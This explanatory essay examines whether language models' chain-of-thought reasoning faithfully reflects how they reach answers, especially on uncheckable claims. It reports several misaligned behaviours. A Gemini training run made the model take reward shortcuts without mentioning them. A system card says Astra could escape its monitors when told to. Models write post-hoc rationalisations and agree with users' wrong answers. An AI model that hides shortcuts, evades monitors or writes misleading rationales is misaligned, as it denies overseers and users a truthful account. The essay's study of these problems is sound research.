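# Chain-of-thought reasoning about unverifiable claims: when to trust it and when to decline an answer

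## What it means to trust reasoning about a claim nobody can check

A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before or with its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. A typical model writes that it needs the third side, gets 13 cm from Pythagoras's theorem, adds up the three sides and concludes that the perimeter is 30 cm. This looks like a pupil's written working, so it is easy to read it as a record of how the model arrived at 30.

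An unverifiable claim is one whose truth the person relying on it cannot check when it matters. People ask language models for such claims about the future, events that left no records, matters of taste and subjects they have never studied. The chain of thought behind one can read as smoothly as a calculation of a triangle's perimeter, which anyone can check with a pencil. The reader has to decide whether to rely on the answer, qualify it or do without it. Since 2023 researchers have developed various tests for whether written reasoning reflects what produced the answer, but they still disagree about what some of those tests establish.

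### Where the text comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, computing each one from the question and everything it has written so far. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that in 2022 researchers found models did better on simple logic and mathematics problems when the prompt contained examples of written-out reasoning, or just an instruction to think step by step. Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, write out reasoning without that instruction. Their developers usually train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and becomes more likely to write the kind of text that led to rewarded answers.

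That procedure does not require the text to describe the computation. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine he doubted that reinforcement learning even gives models an incentive to write reasoning that matches their inner workings.

When a model computes its answer, it has both the question and the chain of thought as input and can draw on either, so the chain may not have caused the answer even though it came first. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes by which the prompt (P) can influence the answer (A). One runs through the chain of thought (C), as P → C → A, and the other is a direct shortcut, P → A. If the answer comes from the shortcut, the chain can agree with it perfectly and still have had no part in producing it.

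The chain can also help the model regardless of what the words mean, because each extra token gives the model more computation before it answers. In 2024 researchers at New York University showed that strings of dots could sometimes replace a readable chain of thought, though Barez and colleagues point out that this worked best after special training. William Merrill, who worked on the study, told Quanta Magazine that "there's no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful in any sense."

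Another reason for doubt is that a network works on many things in parallel and may reach the same result by several routes at once, while prose has to present one line of reasoning in order. Barez and colleagues consider this a lasting cause of mismatch between the text and the computation, although they admit that the evidence comes mainly from smaller models. They also report the opposing view that on hard problems a model needs its intermediate steps, so the text is part of the computation. Both can be true of the same model on different questions. *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an explainer from the Alberta AI institute Amii, describes experiments in which researchers cut or corrupted the written steps, and accuracy fell sharply on difficult benchmarks but hardly at all on easy ones. A reader who has only the text cannot tell whether it was part of the computation.

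### True, sound and faithful

It helps to separate three questions: whether the answer is true, whether the argument is sound, and whether the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what caused the model's answer. This definition of faithfulness goes back to Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who wrote that a faithful interpretation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) quote this in one of their prompts and warn the model that it can fall short by writing something that does not represent its actual reasoning or by leaving out something causally important.

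Logicians call an argument sound when it is valid and its premises are true. Barez and colleagues use the term more loosely to describe reasoning that follows the standards of its subject, such as logic in mathematics or legal constraints in law. The looser sense suits forecasts because a careful argument from good data can still reach a false conclusion.

Faithful reasoning can be wrong. Suppose a model has learned the false rule that the longest side of a right triangle is the sum of the other two. Asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with shorter sides of 5 cm and 12 cm, it writes 5 + 12 = 17, adds 5, 12 and 17, and answers 34 cm. The reasoning is faithful if the model really computed its answer that way, even though the answer is wrong.

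The reverse also happens. Barez and colleagues describe a study in which Lindsey and colleagues traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, on sums such as 36 + 59. Part of the network did ordinary addition, and another part worked like a lookup table for adding something near 36 to something near 60. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached its answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying, the way schools teach it, and left out the lookup altogether. The correct sum is 95 whichever way the model gets there. (The model gave this account on request, after the fact, so it is a close relative of a chain of thought rather than a pure specimen.)

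*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence on how often reasoning is true but unfaithful, or faithful but untrue. Two experts labeled chains of thought from four models, on questions of logic, mathematics, biology and general fact.

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful reasoning | 605 | 189 |
| Unfaithful reasoning | 185 | 204 |

Faithful reasoning is somewhat more likely to be right. In total, 76% of the faithful chains ended in a correct answer, compared with 48% of the unfaithful ones. But nearly a quarter of the correct answers came with unfaithful reasoning, and almost half of the wrong answers came with faithful reasoning. The experts could not see inside the models, so they judged faithfulness by signs in the text, such as skipped steps. The counts therefore measure how faithful the reasoning appears to a careful reader. The models are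 also now old (Gemini 2.5 Flash was among the strongest).

About 42% of the unfaithful chains in that collection were post-hoc rationalisations, meaning that the model wrote the reasoning to support an answer it had already settled on other grounds. Most of the others had gaps, contradictions or steps irrelevant to the question. A rationalisation can be entirely plausible, meaning that a reader finds it convincing, even though it is unfaithful.

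### Four conditions for faithful reasoning

Barez and colleagues break faithfulness down into causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness.

Causal relevance is a property of individual reasoning steps. If someone replaces a step with its logical negation and the model still gives the same answer, the step is causally irrelevant to that answer, however sensible it looks.

Causal dependence requires that the model reach its conclusion because of the written reasoning. Barez and colleagues return to the triangle to show how this can fail. Someone adds a false line to the prompt, "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", and the model copies 32 into its last step without mentioning where the number came from. Every earlier step may be correct, but those steps are not why the model answers 32.

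Completeness means that the reasoning discloses all the critical causes of the answer. The reasoning need not list every operation in the network, and Barez and colleagues accept an idealised account that leaves out the unimportant parts. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that turning a computation spread over a whole network into prose always loses something, and that researchers have sometimes mistaken that loss for unfaithfulness. The disagreement is about which causes count as critical. Leaving the lookup table out of an account of 36 + 59 seems harmless for most purposes. But if a model's forecast merely repeats an opinion that the user let slip in the question, leaving that out misleads the user, who will take the forecast for independent support.

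Barez and colleagues contradict themselves about whether a faithful chain of thought must be sound. They write that soundness is "not a strict requirement", since a model can reason incorrectly and its chain of thought can report the bad reasoning correctly. A few lines later, however, they call all four conditions, including soundness, "jointly necessary". The first statement is the better one. If soundness were necessary, no model could faithfully report its own mistaken reasoning, and the model with the wrong rule about triangles would count as unfaithful merely because its rule is wrong.

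A reader who finds an error in faithful reasoning has good grounds to discount the answer, because the error is also in the process that produced it. If the reasoning is unfaithful, she may object to a flaw that didn't affect the answer or approve an argument that played no part in producing it.

### What stands in the way of a check

Research on questions that models should decline to answer has already sorted them into categories. *Don't Just Say "I don't know"!* (2024) has separate classes for questions about the future and for incomplete, incorrect and ambiguous questions. The stock and Tom examples below come from that paper. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a collection of test questions, uses six overlapping groups: unknown answers, false premises, stale information, subjective matters, missing context and unclear intent. Both schemes classify the question, but someone who has to rely on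 an answer needs to know what prevents checking it and what evidence remains.

| Obstacle | Example | Evidence that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The event lies in the future | What will be the top-performing stock in 2030? | Published projections, how often similar things happened before, and the record of earlier forecasts that have since come due |
| The record is missing or obscure | How many people lived in a city that has held no recent census? | Indirect traces such as satellite images and surveys, and agreement between estimates that use different data |
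| The question lacks a detail or has a false premise | "I went to the park last weekend. Did Tom go with me?" | The wording itself: the reader can supply the detail, test the premise, or get an answer for each possible meaning |
| The matter is one of judgement | Is Lagos a better place to live than Tokyo? | The facts behind the judgement, and how far informed people agree on it |
| The reader lacks the skill | Is this long proof correct? | Other people's checks, software that checks proofs, and the model's results on similar questions with known answers |

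There is no separate row for stale information, because a reader can usually look up what has happened since the model was trained. The last row has no counterpart in either scheme, because it depends on who is asking. For example, in May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Mathematicians can verify the proof, but its correctness is an unverifiable claim for nearly everyone else, who would be sensible to ask a mathematician.

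Only some of the obstacles to checking a claim can be removed. If a question is vague, the user can make it answerable by saying what she means. But a question about 2060 stays open however much detail she adds, so the chain of thought can only provide reasons, some of which she may be able to look up.

### When the reasoning is the only evidence

When an answer can be checked, nobody needs to trust the reasoning behind it. A programmer can run the code and a proof checker can verify the proof, even if the chain of thought is gibberish. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI took roughly this position in Quanta Magazine, saying it was more productive to discuss what the models can do. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, partly agreed. She compared reasoning models with AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structures, whose predictions seem to work although nobody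 understands its inner workings. But she also wants "the right answer for the right reason" in fields where answers can't be checked.

The best-known defence of unfaithful reasoning also depends on someone being able to check the answer. Barez and colleagues imagine a model that reaches a correct diagnosis by copying from similar cases in its training data, then explains it with textbook medicine. The explanation is unfaithful, but it helps a doctor understand and verify the diagnosis. If the doctor had no way to verify the diagnosis, the explanation would only make it more persuasive. Researchers can be persuaded too, and about a fifth of the 1,000 papers that Barez and colleagues examined treat chains of thought as accounts of what the model computed.

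There is also some evidence that unfaithful reasoning is more common where checking is harder. Shen and colleagues found more of it on factual and biological questions than on logic and mathematics, and suggest that models fill gaps in their knowledge with plausible but misleading explanations. Models probably have more of these gaps on questions nobody can check.

A reader can still treat a chain of thought as an argument, looking up the premises and following the inferences herself, in which case it hardly matters what wrote it or why. She can also treat it as testimony, giving the answer weight because a capable model seems to have worked it out with care. That weight is justified only to the extent that the text faithfully reflects how the model reached its answer. In practice, people do both, checking the premises they can and trusting the rest.

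Barez and colleagues give three reasons to hold a machine to this standard even though human experts rationalise too. Others can check a person's account against documents and licences, training can teach a model to hide objectives in a way that people do not normally learn, and researchers may inspect a model's internal activations but may not inspect a person's thoughts. The first reason is weak for claims about the distant future, since a human forecaster's account is also hard to test, but the other two apply to any subject.

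### Lagos and Tokyo

Suppose the editor of a school atlas asks a reasoning model whether Lagos will overtake Tokyo in population before 2060, and the model answers yes, with the chain of thought below. The editor, the model's reply and the 3% growth rate in step 2 are invented, but the populations in step 1 and the forecast for Tokyo in step 4 are published figures, rounded.

1. Lagos has about 17 million inhabitants and Tokyo about 33 million.
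2. Lagos is growing by about 3% a year.
3. At that rate Lagos will have about 36 million inhabitants in 25 years.
4. Tokyo is shrinking and will have about 31 million by then.
5. So Lagos will overtake Tokyo before 2060.

The arithmetic is right and the reasoning is plausible, but the event has not happened yet. Nigeria's current population is also uncertain, because the country has held no census since 2006, according to the Nigerian newspaper Leadership. The question also does not define either city's boundary.

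The boundary matters a great deal. The United Nations' *World Urbanization Prospects 2025* (2025) counts as a city any continuous area with at least 1,500 people per square kilometre and at least 50,000 people. By that definition, Tokyo has 33.4 million inhabitants and is projected to have 30.7 million in 2050. Voronoi's *The 50 Largest Cities in Africa by Population*, a map drawn from the same data, gives Lagos nearly 12.8 million in 2025. Bansal's *World Urbanization Prospects*, a researcher's blog post on the new edition, gives the city's projected population for 2050 as 16.2 million. The UN projections stop in 2050, but extending both trends for ten more years gives Lagos roughly 18 million and Tokyo roughly 30 million, so by this definition the answer is no, by a wide margin.

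*Africa's Urbanisation Dynamics 2025* (2025), by AfDB, Cities Alliance, OECD/SWAC and UCLG Africa, supports the opposite conclusion. It includes growth from cities merging with their neighbours, which accounts for 41% of the projected population growth in the ten agglomerations expected to be Africa's largest in 2050. TheCable's news story about the report, *Abuja, Lagos, Onitsha, Ibadan… six Nigerian cities among fastest-growing in Africa*, puts Lagos at 17.16 million now and 36.9 million in 2050. The 2050 figure is well above the UN's figure for Tokyo, but the report covers only African cities, so it has no comparable figure for Tokyo. Jakarta illustrates how much a change of method can alter a figure. The UN once projected 12 million inhabitants there for 2025 under Indonesia's own definition, but it counts 42 million under the new common definition.

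So the first step of the invented chain compares Lagos with Tokyo using different definitions of a city. An editor who looked up the two numbers separately would find a respectable source for each and miss the error.

Those steps may not have produced the answer. Bansal recalls press coverage of research suggesting that Lagos would be the first city to pass 100 million inhabitants, by 2100, and notes that the UN's 2018 edition forecast 24.4 million for 2035. The UN has since conceded, in its *World Urbanization Prospects 2025 Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), that its earlier city projections tended to be too high. A model trained on years of such text could easily have reached "yes" by association and then written five steps to fit, and its chain of thought would look the same as if it had done the calculation.

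The editor can print the yes, print a qualified answer that names a definition of the city, or leave the question out, which researchers call abstention when a model does it. A wrong yes would stay in classrooms as long as the atlas does, while she would lose only one interesting fact by leaving the question out. She first has to decide how much weight to give the model's answer against the published projections. If the five steps produced that answer, she can set it aside once she notices the mismatch in step 1. She learns little from the mismatch about why the model answered yes if the steps did not produce the answer.

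## Finding out which reasoning text is shown and how training shaped it

So far the atlas editor has assumed that the five steps on her screen are the model's chain of thought. They could instead be a summary that another model wrote, or an explanation that the model made up after answering. She needs to know which she is reading. It also helps to know how the developer trained the model, because training makes some kinds of text more likely, and that text may not be faithful to the model's reasoning.

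### Raw reasoning, summaries and later explanations

The model writes the raw chain of thought before the answer, so the chain may have influenced the answer. A summary usually comes from a second model, which shortens the raw chain for the user. If the user asks afterwards how the model reached its answer, the model writes a new account, which can't have influenced that answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it added 36 and 59 by carrying digits was such an account.

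Many answers also contain an explanation, which the model writes after its reasoning. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, treat this explanation as a separate part of the output. When they planted a flawed argument in the reasoning of models from the Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 families, the models often took a different position in the explanation or the answer than in the reasoning just before it, and gave no reason for the change.

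A summary can be accurate and still leave out the most important line. Suppose the raw chain behind the Lagos forecast contained the sentence "The user seems to expect a yes". A summariser could reasonably omit it as unimportant, and the editor would never learn that the chain mentioned her expectations. After summaries replaced the detailed reasoning in Google's AI Studio, users complained in a forum thread called *Massive Regression*. One of them had often discovered from the full text that the model had misunderstood the question or failed to process a document.

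OpenAI hid the raw chain of thought when it released o1 in 2024 and showed users a summary. Anthropic began condensing long chains with its Claude 4 models in 2025. Developers have a commercial reason to hide the raw text, since competitors can train models on it. DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in 2025, and anyone who runs a model with published weights can read everything it writes. A panel labelled "thinking" may contain the raw chain or a summary. Displays also change between releases, and the same model may show different text in an app and through a programming interface, so the editor should check the current documentation for her product.

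Access also limits what researchers can test. Han and colleagues ran their main experiments on twelve open models because closed ones often have safeguards against editing the reasoning. When the researchers tried to insert reasoning through ordinary conversation, the closed models often treated it as the user's words. Much of the evidence on faithfulness therefore comes from open models, which are usually weaker than the closed ones most people use.

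### Reasoning that never becomes text

Even the raw chain leaves out some of the reasoning, because every language model does part of its work in many layers of calculation between one token and the next. Some newer designs let a model do much more of this unwritten work between words, or reason without writing any of it out.

In latent chain-of-thought reasoning, the model carries its intermediate steps as lists of numbers. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) describes how this works. After reading the question, the model feeds the numbers from its last layer back in as its next input instead of picking a word. It repeats this several times, then writes the answer in ordinary text. The user sees an answer such as "The answer is 60" without any working.

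A looped Transformer still writes tokens but does more computation before each one. A Transformer, the network design behind most language models, ordinarily sends a token through each of its layers once. A looped one sends it through the same block of layers several times, so 32 layers used twice give the same depth of calculation as 64 layers used once. This is also called recurrent depth.

In early September 2026 The Information, a technology publication, reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, which reuses layers in a loop, in its forthcoming model Astra. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible, according to Kahn (2026) in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future ...*. Astra still writes a chain of thought, which OpenAI monitors. Kahn's statement that a looped model's only output in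 natural language is its final answer would be true of a model that did all its reasoning in the loops, but it is not true of Astra. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, points out that reusing layers does not by itself suppress the visible reasoning, although a model that gets more done in each pass may need fewer written steps. Making an ordinary model bigger can also reduce the number of written steps it needs.

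The essay *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the depth of calculation in Astra is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. Depth here means the number of operations that must happen one after another. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes that companies disclose a measure of this kind, as a rough indicator of how much step-by-step work a model can do without writing it down.

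Pachocki's figure is reassuring about Astra as OpenAI runs it, but Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied that the statement is compatible with a "dial" that OpenAI has set low and could easily turn up. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that in some looped designs information can pass from one token to the next without going through the text. Limiting the loops for each token would then not limit the hidden reasoning over a whole answer. OpenAI has not published enough about Astra's design to show whether this applies.

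How much Astra can do without writing out its reasoning matters more to a reader of that reasoning than how its designers achieved this. If a model could have answered without its written steps, those steps are weaker evidence of how it did answer. OpenAI's system card, the safety document it published with the model, reports that Astra could escape its monitors in tests that instructed it to do so, although overall it broke safety restrictions less often than an earlier model. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on that document, notes that Astra has become much better at completing tasks without a chain of thought. It also quotes Pachocki's admission that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

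Losing the text may matter less than it seems on some questions. Ferreira and colleagues compared models that reason in words with models that reason in hidden states, all built from the same small network of about a billion parameters. They included the correct answer in some questions, presented as a user's opinion, trained the models to use it, and then tried to detect which answers had changed because of it. Some detectors read the model's text, and another was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations.

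Written reasoning helped the text-reading detectors on school mathematics, because a model that had taken the answer from the user often wrote working that did not match it. It helped them much less on commonsense questions, where many different arguments can support the same answer. The probe did well on both kinds of question, whether or not the model had written its reasoning down. The Lagos forecast resembles the commonsense questions, because a model can find plausible reasons for a yes or a no. The experiment used tiny models with very short chains, so it is a poor guide to how Astra would behave, but the reason for the difference between the two kinds of question does not depend on model size.

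### What a reward for correct answers does

Developers train reasoning models mainly on problems with known answers, such as mathematics and programming. One round of training goes roughly like this:

1. The model writes several attempts at a problem, each with a chain of thought and an answer.
2. A program compares each answer with the known one and gives, say, 1 point for a match and 0 otherwise, sometimes with a small bonus for the right format.
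3. The training procedure makes the text of the better attempts more likely in future, including all the reasoning in them.

Suppose the problem is again the perimeter of the triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. In one attempt the model calculates it. In another it recalls the answer 30 from a similar problem and writes some geometry around it. Both attempts score 1 point, so step 3 reinforces the faithful chain and the unfaithful one equally. Training gives the model some indirect incentive to reason usefully on hard problems, where it may need the steps to earn the point, but not on easy ones. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) has this conclusion as its title.

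Rewarding only the final answer can also make the reasoning worse. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports that small models trained this way to answer questions from a supplied document made more claims that the document didn't support, even in chains that ended in a correct answer.

The widely repeated finding that this kind of training lowers faithfulness by 10 to 14 points comes from Han and colleagues. They compared published versions of two 7-billion-parameter models, MiMo-7B and Olmo-3-7B. The versions differed in their later training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example solutions. The figures below are the percentages of tested cases in which the reasoning counted as faithful.

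| Later training | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 59.33 | 65.87 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.05 | 61.38 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.74 | no figure |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 46.32 | 50.93 |

Reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning lowered the score by almost 14 points in MiMo-7B and by just over 10 in Olmo-3-7B. Reinforcement learning alone hardly changed MiMo-7B's score, although fewer questions qualified for that comparison. So the finding concerns supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning in two fairly small models.

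The result also depends on an unusual definition of faithfulness. Han and colleagues planted a plausible but flawed argument at the start of the model's reasoning, opposing the position the model had taken without it, and let the model continue. They counted the model as faithful if the planted argument changed the position of its reasoning or answer, and if the model never switched position without giving a reason. A model that openly points out the planted mistake and returns to its first answer therefore counts as unfaithful, which seems wrong. In most of the failures, however, the model changed position without explanation, and that is a real defect in a text that people read as an account of the answer. The drop of 10 to 14 points was measured with planted mistakes, so it doesn't show how much more often reasoning is unfaithful in normal use.

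Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, concluded nearly the opposite, that reinforcement learning makes models use their written steps. They removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models and checked whether the answer changed. With o4-mini, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, removing a sentence changed the answer 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks. Most general-purpose models stayed below 18%.

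Their grouping of the models is shaky. They classed Grok-4's reasoning mode as not trained by reinforcement learning because of how it behaved in the test, though they admitted that its developer, xAI, had not disclosed its training method. The two DeepSeek models in their reinforcement-learning group learned by imitating a larger model's output. That leaves o4-mini as the only clear case. The two papers also measure different things, since a model can depend heavily on its own steps and still handle a planted error badly. The editor cannot judge whether the five steps are faithful just by knowing that a developer used reinforcement learning.

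### When there is no correct answer to reward

Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2060 against the truth, so developers train models on such questions using raters' judgement, a rubric, or a supplied reference answer. Each can reward a convincing argument that the model didn't use to reach its answer.

Raters, who may be people or other models, compare responses and pick the one they prefer. They see only the text, so a rater who cannot check the forecast has to go by how well the argument reads. Models can easily write arguments that read well but are wrong. To build their test, Han and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 write flawed arguments for specific wrong answers. They then used GPT-5 to remove arguments that failed other checks or whose flaw a non-expert would not find believable, which left 7,186 of 8,499 items. This does not show that training with raters produces such arguments, since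 o3 wrote them on request. But if a model wrote one during training, an inexpert rater would probably reward it.

A rubric lists features that a good response should have. For the Lagos question, it might include population figures, a growth rate, a counterargument and a clear conclusion. The model can supply all of these after settling on an answer by other means. Han and colleagues provide some evidence that scoring the form of reasoning does not detect this. They applied a reward that gives points for reasoning laid out in steps, taken from Open-R1, a public reconstruction of DeepSeek's training method. Reasoning that changed position without explanation scored 0.67 on average, and consistent reasoning scored 0.63. The difference is small and was reversed in two of the four models, so the reward was close to useless for telling the two kinds of reasoning apart.

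Training with reference answers rewards the model for agreeing with what an expert or a stronger model wrote. Some methods also reward reasoning that makes the reference answer more probable. If the reference answer to the Lagos question is yes, a chain that leads smoothly to yes will then score well, whether or not the model derived anything, and even if the reference is wrong.

### Reasoning generated backwards from a known answer

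Developers also use reference answers to create training data. They often have many questions with good answers but no record of the reasoning, so they show a model the question and the answer and have it write a chain of thought that connects them. They can then train another model to imitate the result. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how seeing the answer affects the chain of thought in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*.

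The model that writes the chain has the answer in advance, but the model trained on that chain will have to answer new questions without it. Peng and colleagues argue that the second model learns a confident style that goes straight to the conclusion without exploring alternatives. This works badly when the conclusion is unknown, especially on questions unlike those in the training data.

They measured the influence of the visible answer in three ways. The simplest counts how many of the answer's distinctive words turn up in the reasoning. The next looks at the writing process. At each point in the text, the researchers compare how uncertain the model is about its next token with and without sight of the answer. If *Q* is the question, *A* the answer, *R* the reasoning and *R*₍<ₜ₎ the part already written before token *t*, the measure is the average of

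H(next token | *Q*, *R*₍<ₜ₎) − H(next token | *Q*, *A*, *R*₍<ₜ₎),

where H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. A large difference means that the answer was steering the text all the way through, even if none of its words appear.

The third measure is how much of the answer someone could recover from the reasoning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model needs 2 bits per token to encode the answer given only the question, but 0.5 bits given the reasoning as well. The reasoning has removed 75% of the uncertainty, so the score is 0.75. A high score is not a problem by itself, because good reasoning should make its conclusion more likely, but a very high score may mean that the reasoning contains the answer in other words.

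Peng and colleagues found that telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end reduced the overlap in words but made the writing depend more on the answer. They attribute this to the model having to keep track of the answer in order to avoid it. They had more success when the model first wrote an outline of abstract steps, such as "calculate the ratio" without the number, and then filled in the reasoning. This lowered all three measures, and models that learned from a refined version of the method scored up to 10 points higher on benchmarks than models trained on chains written under the instruction to hide the answer.

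The model can still see the answer while it writes the outline, so the method weakens the answer's influence without removing it. Peng and colleagues used 10,000 requests from LMArena, a site where people ask chatbots all kinds of questions. Many such requests have no answer that a program could check, and these are the questions for which developers have most reason to generate reasoning backwards from an answer. The invented Lagos chain, whose five steps go directly to yes, is written in the style that Peng and colleagues warn about.

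### Penalising what the model writes

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut here is a way of earning the reward without doing the task as intended, such as writing code that passes the tests but does not solve the problem.

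Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that over the course of training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run in which the training process could no longer see the reasoning, the model went on mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, according to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The penalty is therefore the likely reason the model mentioned shortcuts less.

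The 61% fall exaggerates how much the model stopped admitting. If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number that the model mentioned fell from about 89 to about 80, while the number it did not mention rose from about 11 to about 46. The model still mentioned most of its shortcuts, but it used far fewer of the telltale words, so someone who counted only those words would have wrongly concluded that it was taking fewer shortcuts.

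This was one small run, and Google did not use it for any released model. Google cites it as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The same thing could happen to admissions that matter for unverifiable claims. If raters mark down a chain of thought that contains "I am mostly guessing the growth rate", the model may learn to leave out that sentence and keep guessing.

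### Training for faithful reasoning

Researchers have also tried rewarding faithfulness directly, but they define it differently. Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, credit individual steps and penalise unsupported ones. Their models made fewer unsupported claims and answered at least as accurately as before. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* presents a different method, also called FaithRL, with similar gains on questions about supplied documents. Both methods train the model to write steps backed by evidence, which helps a reader who treats the chain as an argument, but a well-supported step may still have had no influence on the answer.

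Other methods target the connection between the reasoning text and the answer. Hase and Potts's counterfactual simulation training rewards reasoning that helps someone predict the model's answers to altered questions. *CRoS* (2026) reports that a reward based on scrambled chains of thought improved both accuracy and faithfulness. Basu and Chakraborty propose deleting a random reasoning step during training and rewarding the model if its answer changes, because a changed answer means the model was using that step.

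Basu and Chakraborty tried their method on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 200 mathematics problems. The trained model's average reward was −0.14, or −0.13 with an added safeguard, compared with −0.34 for training on correct answers alone. They did not measure whether the model depended more on its reasoning after training, so these scores do not show that it became more faithful. The reward would also penalise a model that had two good independent arguments for an answer and rightly kept the answer after losing one of them. Dependence on the written steps does not guarantee that they mention everything important. In the same paper, the models that depended most on their steps were also more inclined to agree with a user's wrong answer.

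The editor cannot apply any of these methods herself or replace them with a better prompt. Basu and Chakraborty asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each of its steps was necessary and what would change without it. The model wrote about 18 steps per question, up from about 12, but the share of steps whose removal changed the answer rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

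## Testing whether the answer depends on the written steps

A dependence test can show whether the five steps produced the answer about Lagos. Someone alters or cuts the chain of thought and checks whether the answer changes. If the model answers yes with the original steps, with no steps, and with false numbers in the steps, the steps probably had little effect on the answer.

### Five ways to disturb the reasoning

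*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first four tests in the table. *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) added the fifth, which alters the model instead of the text.

| Test | What the researcher does | What she measures | What a positive result means |
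|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Cuts the chain after each sentence in turn and demands an answer | How often the answer matches the one after the full chain | If early matches are rare, the answer was still open while the model wrote |
| Added mistake | Puts a mistake into one sentence and lets the model write the rest | How often the final answer changes | The model takes the text into account |
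| Paraphrase | Has a model reword the beginning, then lets the original model continue | Whether accuracy falls | The exact wording carried information that a reader could not see |
| Filler | Replaces the chain with rows of dots | Whether accuracy rises above the level with no chain | Extra computation helps, whatever the words mean |
| Unlearning | Retrains the model to make one sentence less likely, then asks the question without a chain | Whether the answer changes | The model used what the sentence says, even if it did not need to write it down |

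A positive result from paraphrase or filler counts against the readable text, because something other than its meaning is helping the model.

Suppose a researcher changes step 2 of the Lagos chain from 3% growth a year to 1%. Lagos would then reach about 22 million in 25 years, far below Tokyo's 31 million, so a model that relies on the growth rate should now answer no. If it still answers yes, its answer probably did not depend on the growth rate, although the model may instead have corrected the rate. For a forecast, the inserted "mistake" may even be closer to the truth than the original, since the UN's projection for Lagos implies growth of just under 1% a year.

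### Measuring how early the answer settles

Lanham and colleagues turned the truncation test into a single score. They sampled 100 chains for each question, cut each chain after every sentence, and recorded how often the model gave the same answer as it did with the full chain. They plotted these percentages against the share of the chain shown and used the area above the curve as the score. The score is 0 if the answer never changes, and it is larger the later the answer settles.

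Here is an invented run of 100 five-step chains on the Lagos question.

| Steps shown | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as after the full chain | 70% | 72% | 76% | 90% | 96% | 100% |

Joining the points with straight lines gives five strips of equal width under the curve, with average heights of 0.71, 0.74, 0.83, 0.93 and 0.98. The area under the curve is their mean, 0.838, so the area over it is 1 − 0.838, or about 0.16. When chains differ in length, Lanham and colleagues calculate the area separately for each length and weight it by the share of chains with that length.

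In this run the model would have given the same answer 70% of the time without writing anything. The largest jump comes at step 3, where the model calculates Lagos's future population. Two answers to a yes-or-no question often agree by chance, which lowers the score. A model that guessed at random until the last step would score 0.45 on a yes-or-no question and 0.72 on a question with five options. A score of 0.16 on the Lagos question is therefore weaker evidence that the answer doesn't depend on the written steps than the same score would be on a five-option question.

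*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* uses a more recent version of this test, which cuts the chain after every token and measures the probability the model assigns to its final answer. If *p*ₖ is that probability after *k* tokens and *p*_T is the probability after all *T* tokens, the score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between *p*ₖ and *p*_T, averaged over *k*. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The score can detect a shift from 55% to 95% confidence in "yes", which checking only whether the answers match would miss.

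None of these scores requires the correct answer, because they compare the model's early answers with its own final one.

### What the tests found in 2023

Lanham and colleagues ran their tests on an Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The table covers five of them. A higher score means that the answer depended more on the chain.

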